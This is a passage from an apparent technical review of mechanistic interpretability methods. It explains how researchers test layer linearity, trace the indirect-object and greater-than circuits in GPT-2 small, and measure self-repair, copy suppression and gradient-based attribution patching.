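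An exact map of this kind is also not unique. If a gated unit multiplies 2 by 3, we can freeze the 2 and attribute the output of 6 to the second branch, or freeze the 3 and attribute it to the first, and both accounts are exact. The frozen matrices are useful for dividing one output into contributions, and Golden found that only a few directions in them matter much. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main output directions corresponded to words such as "most", which was the model's prediction. But because the matrices have to be recomputed for every prompt, they are not evidence that a module applies fixed weights to its features.

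### Why adjacent layers look almost linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, made a claim about many inputs at once. They collected the stream vectors X at one layer and Y at the next, centred both sets, scaled each to a total length of 1, and looked for the matrix A that best turns X into Y:

score = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

A perfect linear map scores 1. Decoder models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families scored about 0.99.

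This result is much less surprising given that Y is X plus whatever the layer added. Suppose a layer adds a vector of pure noise one tenth as long as the stream, which no linear map can predict from X. Predicting Y by copying X leaves only about 1% of Y's squared length unexplained, so the score is about 0.99. A layer could therefore reach the reported score even if its own contribution were completely unpredictable.

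Razzhigaev and colleagues partly explain the score this way. They found that each layer's contribution is small compared with the residual stream, and that linearity drops significantly when they subtract the layer's input from its output and score only the difference. Removing some of the most linear layers also did little harm, as one would expect if those layers added little.

The score without the carried-over part is the one that matters for circuits, and training can change it even when the architecture stays the same. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised it in all seven models they tested, on all four tasks, by 0.004 to 0.382. An average score can also hide rare exceptions. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens had far larger errors than the rest, and Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that these spikes strongly influence what the model does. That is still a hypothesis,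 but it is a good reason to look at the errors token by token.

### What MLP layers write

Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer without a separate gate outputs

Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

where k_i is the vector that neuron i compares with the input, v_i is the vector it writes, and f is the activation function. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the k_i keys and the v_i values. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the layer's output favoured most was not the favourite of any single neuron, so the output was usually a blend.

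Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined the value vectors one at a time. They multiplied each by the unembedding matrix and had graduate students look for themes among the 30 highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, 36.7% of these tokens belonged to a theme, such as drinks or relative pronouns, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The outputs of whole layers were harder to interpret. Excluding themes made up of function words and punctuation, 11.8% of their top tokens belonged to a theme in GPT-2 and 19.7% in the Wikipedia model. The layers built predictions mainly by raising the scores of likely words, and much less by lowering the scores of others.

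Many of the vectors an MLP layer adds are therefore interpretable. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum and, as its title indicates, finds these vectors nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features. The layer is still not linear in its input. Each vector v_i is fixed, but its coefficient f(x · k_i) can be zero in one sentence and large in the next.

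Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tested whether an MLP update keeps its effect outside its original context. When GPT2-Medium answers a question about Poland's capital, the top prediction in the residual stream is "Poland" until the layer 19 MLP adds a vector that changes it to "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with it while the model processed a repeated string of nonsense, "table mug free China". This made "Beijing" the top prediction. They did the same with vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense.

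| Task | Target became the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capital letter | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

In the remaining cases the target usually moved up without reaching first place. For capitals, its average rank improved from about 10th to 3rd.

The same vector turns Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing, so the model can get from a country to its capital by adding a constant vector. This resembles word2vec, an early method of representing words as vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The researchers inserted the vector by hand, so the experiment doesn't show what makes the MLP layer write it, and a threshold could well be involved. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, and its effects on capitals and past tenses were smaller in GPT-J. *Vector Arithmetic in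 Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) adds that such arithmetic works only within a subspace that carries word meaning, since the stream also holds spelling and other information that interferes.

### Relations that are linear and relations that aren't

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a longer stretch of computation, which runs through many modules. It starts from the vector s for a subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer. It ends at the final vector o, from which the model predicts an object, such as "trumpet". For each relation, they approximated all of this by

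o ≈ βWs + b

W is the average of the model's derivatives over eight example subjects, and b is calculated to match. The number β is a correction that is the same for every relation in a given model.

They tried 47 relations on GPT-J and counted how often the formula's top token matched the model's for new subjects. For almost half the relations, it matched more than 60% of the time. Depending on the prompt's wording, the rate was 84 to 87% for capital cities, 92 to 93% for superlatives and 41 to 46% for occupations. For company chief executives, no linear method they tried got above 6%, although GPT-J named dozens of them correctly. Adding a fixed vector to s, with no matrix, did worse than the full formula, so the arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues found isn't enough for relations in general.

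Hernandez and colleagues also edited vectors to change the model's output. To make it output "guitar" as the instrument Miles Davis plays, they used an approximate inverse of W to calculate what to add to his vector. Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, and 94% of the time for capital cities. The researchers chose the layer where the edits worked best, which raises the success rate somewhat. An edit can also succeed when the formula is only roughly right, because the model's later layers finish the computation.

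Even the successful cases are not strictly linear, since they need the correction β. With β = 0, which leaves only the constant b, the formula matched the model 17% of the time. With the measured slope (β = 1) it matched 43%, and with β = 2.25 it matched 59%. For sports, the model's output changed between subjects by about 2.5 times as much as W predicted, and for capital cities by more than 4 times as much. Hernandez and colleagues expect some error in scale because of normalisation, but a function that is flat around each subject and steep in between would produce the same pattern.

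The uneven results have held up on newer models. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, ran the test on OLMo-3-7B and got a match rate of 87.5% for capital cities and 7.5% for people's fathers. They argue that the difference depends mostly on what the subject's vector already contains. To measure this, they estimated what the model was ready to output about each subject after the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", which mentions no relation. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer when asked about a relation, whether or not that answer was correct. The ranking correlated with the match rate at 0.74 across 28 relations. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and in some of these a simpler reading of the subject's vector predicted the match rate as well or better.

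They also tested what each term of the formula contributes, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The formula for capitals got 12 right. It still got 12 when they kept its constant b but took the term βWs from the formula for largest cities. The constant alone got none. On this small sample, then, the constant selects the relation and the matrix term supplies what the model associates with the subject, which is close to the account from Merullo and colleagues.

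Some match rates are less informative than they seem because both studies score only the first token of an answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked where people had studied, the model's first token for 54 of 91 people was "University", which is easy to match without any information about the person. When a name is ambiguous, a low score can mean that the model associated it with the wrong subject. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top association was with whistleblowing, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for it.

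### How reliably adding a direction changes behaviour

Steering relies on linearity more than any of these experiments, because it adds the same vector to the stream on every input and is meant to have a similar effect each time. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied contrastive activation addition, a standard method that computes this vector from pairs of prompts. The model's answer shows some behaviour in one prompt of each pair but not in the other, and the vector is the average difference between their activations. Braun applied the method to Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

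Steering works on average for many behaviours, but its effect varies between questions, and on some questions it pushes the model the wrong way. Thresholds alone can produce both the variation and the reversals. The ReLU neuron above responded fully, partly or not at all to the same push. If a second neuron subtracts 3 × ReLU(x − 4) from its output, moving x from 3 to 4 raises the combined output by 1, but moving x from 4 to 5 lowers it by 2.

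Braun found two signs that a behaviour will be easier to steer, which researchers can check before steering the model. The differences between paired activations point in similar directions, so their average represents most of them, and activations with and without the behaviour separate clearly along the steering vector. Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so success with one vector is weak evidence that it is the only direction for that behaviour.

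Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. The two signs are consistent with this explanation, and it may be right. But a steering vector passes through every later layer before it affects the answer, so the modules that read a feature could make steering uneven even if the feature is stored perfectly linearly. Separating these explanations would require measuring the effect at the next module as well as at the output, and reporting how often the effect has the wrong sign along with its average.

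## Finding the heads and layers behind a behaviour

The tests described so far start with a feature or module the researcher has already picked. To find a circuit, researchers instead start with a behaviour and search the whole model for the parts responsible. They developed the standard methods around 2022 and 2023, largely on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model is tiny by current standards and its circuits are now mainly of historical interest, but newer methods still use the same set-up.

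### Prompts, measures and ablations

The behaviour has to be narrow enough to score automatically. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, each a single token so that words line up across sentences. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

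Next, each prompt needs a partner that differs in one known respect. The choice of partner determines what the experiment can find.

| Partner prompt | Right answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | John | The right name and its position |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | John | The right name only |
| When Anna and Tom …, Sarah gave | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |

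A part of the model that detects English, or that predicts a person after "gave a drink to", does the same thing on most of these prompts, so comparing them will miss it, however important it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends small differences between prompts for exploring a model and a wide range of differences for confirming a finished circuit.

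The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calculates that a difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability still averages only 49%, because other continuations such as "the" take a share. That probability therefore depends on both whether the model predicts a name at all and which name it predicts.

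Logit difference also suits the residual stream because the modules' direct contributions to it add up, while their effects on a probability don't. For example, raising a token's logit by 1 can take its probability from 1% to 2.7%, from 50% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.6%.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion of a patching experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examined which token positions matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. A ratio of how strongly the effects favoured the last token of the subject was 4.33 when measured with probability but 1.22 with logit difference. Logit difference can mislead too, because it doesn't change when an intervention lowers the logits of both answers being compared by the same amount.

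Finally, the researcher needs a way to remove a part's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, perhaps because later modules rely on a part's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved whatever those sentences share, including the repeated name that the circuit has to detect.

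### Scoring a whole circuit

Let m(X) be the average score when everything outside the set of parts X is ablated. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and the complement is everything in M that isn't in C. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

completeness = (m(complement) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 and the fully ablated model has 0.2. If the circuit alone scores 2.44, its faithfulness is 2.24 / 2.8 = 0.8. If the rest of the model scores 0.48 without the circuit, completeness is 0.28 / 2.8 = 0.1. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it means that little of the ability survives outside the circuit.

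A circuit can be faithful and still incomplete. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit containing only one route scores close to 1 for faithfulness, but so does the rest of the model. Both scores depend on the choice of prompts and ablation, sometimes heavily.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution takes the least compute of the methods for finding important parts, because it needs only one run of the model. It applies the earlier calculation of one head's direct contribution to the logit for "are" to the difference between two logits. For the IOI sentence, the researcher takes what each module writes at the last word, "to", scales it by that run's final normalisation, and computes the dot product of the result with the unembedding row for "Mary" minus the row for "John".

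A head that scores +1.2 raised the logit difference by 1.2 through its own output. The method doesn't count the contribution of a head that only passes information to later modules, and it counts a head's output in full even if later modules cancel it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a part's total effect, including its effect through later modules. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as two prompts and three runs. In the IOI case, the researcher first runs the model on the original sentence and saves its activations. The second run uses the partner sentence, in which Mary gives the drink. The third repeats the second but replaces one activation, such as one head's output at one position, with the saved one. If the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is 3 in the first run and −3 in the second, a patch that brings it to 0 closes half of the gap. The researcher repeats this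 for every head, layer and position of interest. Gradient approximations can estimate the effects of many patches at once.

Denoising patches a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising patches a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the original activation. An activation can pass one test and fail the other.

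| How the parts combine | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| Either is enough | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the case where both are needed with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the pair and makes "Prize" more likely. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings the answer back, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, so denoising would find the neuron but miss the head.

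### Path patching

Patching a head changes every later module that reads from it. To find edges as well as nodes, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which lets the change reach only chosen receivers. A receiver can be the logits or one input of a later head, such as its query. They carried it out as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the partner prompt, and save all activations from both.
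2. Run the original prompt again with every head's output frozen at its original value, except the sender's, which takes its value from the partner prompt. Let the MLP layers and normalisation respond.
3. Save what the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt normally, but give the receiver the saved input, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads prevents the change from passing through them. The change can still pass through MLP layers, so "direct" has a looser meaning here than in direct logit attribution. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalized the technique into a way to state and test claims about which paths matter.

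### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, averaging each measurement over more than 200 prompt pairs. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference. These "name mover" heads attend from "to" back to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to.

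Wang and colleagues tested whether the name mover heads copy names in general. They multiplied the vectors for many names by each head's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". By patching the paths into the name movers' queries, they found four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject), which direct attention away from the repeated name. By patching the paths into those heads' values, they found the heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

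| Class | Heads | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", the first "John" | A mark that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", the first | That the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", the word "went" | The same signal, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", the second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
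| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", "Mary" | More of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", "Mary" | Less of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At "to", mostly the names | More of "Mary" once the name movers are ablated |

Three of these heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have less distinct attention patterns than the table suggests, and the eight backup heads vary in which name they attend to.

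The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the four heads' outputs with their outputs on specially altered sentences. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
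| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If each signal counts as +1 when original, −1 when reversed and 0 when random, the formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name fits the six results with an average error of 7% of the original score. The two signals therefore nearly pass the addition test for linear features. The position signal also appears to be relative, since the logit difference hardly changed when Wang and colleagues used outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two Johns.

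### How well the circuit holds up

The circuit alone had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. This figure doesn't subtract a fully ablated baseline, so it equals faithfulness as defined above only if that baseline is zero. The circuit also leaves the MLP layers intact. GPT-2 small can still do the task if any one MLP layer other than the first is removed, but it fails if all the later ones are removed together, and Wang and colleagues didn't explain what these later layers contribute.

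Their test of completeness was stricter than the ratio above. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked that the two still scored alike. (Removing the whole circuit from both gives the numerator of the ratio.) Removing random sets or whole classes of heads caused only small gaps between the two scores. But when they searched for the worst set one head at a time, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which means the circuit leaves out something the model can use.

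Under this explanation, the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, so repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives the drink, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

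*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) later found related structure in larger models. It looked for small subspaces that control the answer at the second "John" and the final word, where most of the original circuit operates. Intervening on these subspaces reversed the answer in three sizes of GPT-2 and in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. With the smallest subspaces, removing only the one at the second "John" reduced GPT-2 small's performance to about chance. The other five models fell to chance only when both were removed, so they probably have routes to the answer that bypass one of the two positions.

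The list of heads, however, is specific to one training run. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that another group trained from different random starting points. It searched for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task. At its stricter threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 small needed four heads, at least among the candidates searched, and the other models needed two or three. These counts are compatible with the 26 heads above because a sufficient set can leave out heads that the model uses.

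### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a behaviour that requires a calculation, whereas name movers copy something already in the prompt. It prompts GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. Because many endings are correct, the paper measures the total probability of the later years minus the total probability of the others. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%. The partner prompts change the start year's last two digits to 01, which makes nearly every ending correct, so the model no longer needs to give the early ones low probability.

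Path patching identified seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and MLP layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to the start year and write it to the end of the sentence, where their output raises the logit of the start year itself ("32"). The MLP layers turn this into a comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years, which limits how long the predicted war or dynasty lasts. Layer 8 works mostly through the later MLP layers. Corrupting its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, and corrupting its paths through the other MLP layers lowered it by 39%.

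The comparison has to come from many neurons whose activity depends on the start year in different ways, because a single neuron always writes the same vector and can only vary its strength. For example, a neuron that raises the years 50 to 99 raises those same years whether the start year is 32 or 70. Hanna and colleagues added up the outputs of the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 and got a rough version of greater-than.

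The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, when everything outside the circuit received the 01 prompts, and −36.6% when only the circuit received them. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) retested the heads with every MLP layer intact and got 0.768, compared with 0.727 when most MLP layers were ablated. Much the same heads are therefore enough whether the MLP layers are intact or mostly ablated.

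How the MLP layers read the year is less clear. The vectors entering them lie in order of year when projected onto two dimensions, but removing those dimensions hardly affected performance. Hanna and colleagues also removed all the information about the year that a linear probe could read from the heads' outputs, and the score fell only to 64.7%. As with the birth-year probes, the model does not necessarily depend on a pattern that is easy to read from its activations.

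The same circuit works for some other prompts, including price ranges, but it also operates when it shouldn't. Given the prompt "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses this circuit and wrongly predicts years after 32.

### Heads that lower a score

In the IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general mechanism. Earlier modules predict a word that has already appeared, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head then attends from the current position to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the IOI task, the name movers predict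 "Mary", a name already in the text, so the head lowers its logit.

The weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head writes when it attends to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was an earlier copy of that token.

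To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they ablated everything the head does except copy suppression. On web text, copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. This is unusually broad evidence for the role of a single head, though the account doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. A similar calculation identified two of the most negative heads in GPT-2 Medium, and the Pythia models showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

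### Modules that erase what others wrote

Copy suppression lowers a prediction. A module can also delete another module's output from the stream, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. They tracked how much of a head's output b remains in the stream r with the projection ratio

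(r · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is 1 when the stream contains all of the head's output and 0 when it contains none. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through layer 1, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction, and together they remove about 91% of the output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted the layer 0 head's output from what those six heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91. So what the six heads write depends on the layer 0 head's output.

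Direct logit attribution does not show when one head cancels another's output. Suppose an early head writes a vector that would add 0.8 to a logit, and a later head removes it. The method scores the heads at +0.8 and −0.8, so both appear important, although together they have no effect on the answer.

To demonstrate the error, Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts whose answers aligned with the early head's output. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution gave the head a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score stayed the same, so its effect on the answer can't have depended on the cupboard sentence. The scores of other high-scoring heads changed a great deal. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging attribution over varied prompts with different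 answers and checking it with activation patching.

### Self-repair

Activation patching can also mislead because the rest of the model can compensate for the component being changed. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup heads began to copy "Mary", and the negative heads lowered the logit for "Mary" less. Wang and colleagues guessed that this happened because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy.

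McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that dropout can't be the whole explanation for why later layers compensate when an earlier one is ablated. They studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In their examples, when they ablated an important attention layer such as layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and later MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In most layers, a module's direct effect on the answer poorly predicted the effect of ablating it.

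Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined the amount of self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases, ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

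The final normalisation can partly compensate for a removed head without any other head or neuron changing its output. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor scales up the rest by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69 and the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

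Erasure accounts for more of the self-repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression works the same way. In the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops. Rushing and Nanda also saw them copying names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes only their role in this task.

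It is tempting to picture the other parts as detecting a failure and stepping in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on. They varied the strength λ of an upstream signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it, and measured how much each later part contributed to the answer. For most parts, a straight line fitted well:

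contribution = own + γλ

A part with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5 normally contributes −0.3, so it works against the answer. Removing the signal changes its contribution to +0.2. In an ablation experiment, the part therefore appears to compensate for the missing signal, although its coefficients haven't changed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the contributions at held-out intermediate strengths. The response levelled off beyond a full reversal of the signal.

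In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the rule. This is good evidence against a special repair mechanism in those cases, but it leaves three heads unexplained, and the 81 directions were chosen for writing words related to truth or falsity. Their result is also a reason not to compare scores from different ablation types, because zeros, averages and swapped activations change the signal by different amounts and so produce different amounts of compensation.

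Self-repair can change which parts look important. Suppose head A contributes 1.0 and the rest of the model compensates for 70% of its loss, while head B contributes 0.4 and nothing compensates for it. Ablation scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.4, so B ranks higher even though A has the larger direct effect. Rushing and Nanda think this seldom ruins a circuit analysis, since a few parts usually matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. Parts near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

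Backup heads are especially easy to miss, because ablating one does little while the name movers still work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much more each one matters once the three name movers are removed. The ranking placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary one-at-a-time ablation. However, a researcher must know in advance which heads to remove.

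## Scoring many parts at once with gradients

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every part it tests. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers but 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Testing each edge on 100 pairs of prompts would take more than 3 million runs. Testing smaller units, such as neurons, would take far more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on one 1,024-token prompt.

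### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with every edge in place and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the edge's value with its value on the partner prompt and running the model. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

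On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never restores an edge it has removed. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found one task where the order of testing changed the results. Small losses can also accumulate, because the algorithm compares each removal with the graph as already pruned. With τ at 0.01, it would accept 200 removals that each cause a loss of 0.009, for a total of 1.8.

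ACDC also tends to miss the heads that lower the right answer's score. It didn't recover the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. It still has to run the model on the whole set of prompts for every edge it tests.

### A straight-line estimate

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of each patch instead of measuring it. Let m(a) be the score on the task when one activation has the value a and the rest of the model runs as usual. If a is the activation's value on the original prompt and a′ its value on the partner prompt, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

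m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

so the estimated effect of the patch is (a′ − a) · ∇m(a), the difference in activation times the gradient. For example, if the activation changes from (1, 1) to (3, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the gradient for every activation in the model in one backward pass. Two forward passes give a and a′, so three passes are enough to score every part on that pair of prompts. Nanda estimates that scoring all 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL this way at each position of a 100-token prompt is about 30,000 times faster than patching them one by one.

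Unlike direct logit attribution, the gradient includes effects that pass through later modules. Scores add up within a layer, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because an early head's score includes its effects through later heads.

Nanda took the gradient on the corrupted prompt, which estimates the effect of denoising. Most later papers take it on the original prompt, which estimates the effect of noising. The two estimates can disagree for the same reasons that the real interventions do. Both are reasonably accurate for small changes, such as changing one head's output, but poor for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream at a position.

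### Where the slope misleads

Suppose an activation a affects the score m only above a threshold, with m(a) = max(0, a − 1). Its clean value is 0 and its patched value is 3, so the true effect of the patch is m(3) − m(0) = 2. But the function is flat at a = 0, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimated effect is 3 × 0 = 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies near-zero gradients like this one as the case where the approximation is unreliable.

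Taking the gradient at the patched value, 3, gives a slope of 1 and an estimate of 3, which is too high. Integrated gradients, a method first developed for finding which inputs matter to a network, instead averages the slope along the path between the original and patched values. At the ten points 3.0, 2.7, 2.4, ..., 0.3, the slope is 1 at the seven points above the threshold and 0 at the other three. The average is 0.7, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. With 100 evenly spaced points, it would be 2.01.

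| Where the gradient is taken | Average slope | Estimate (true effect: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched value, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ten points from 3.0 to 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Attention has flat regions too. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and one scores 5 higher, which gives it 99.3% of the attention. If patching the query changes the gap from 5 to −1, that token's share falls to 26.9%, a drop of 72 percentage points. The slope at the clean value predicts a drop of only 4 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys in Pythia-12B whose real effects were large but whose estimated effects ranked low, especially where patching changed the attention pattern a lot. They correct for this by recomputing the attention pattern exactly after patching a query or key and using the gradient only for what follows. For all queries and keys together, this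 takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

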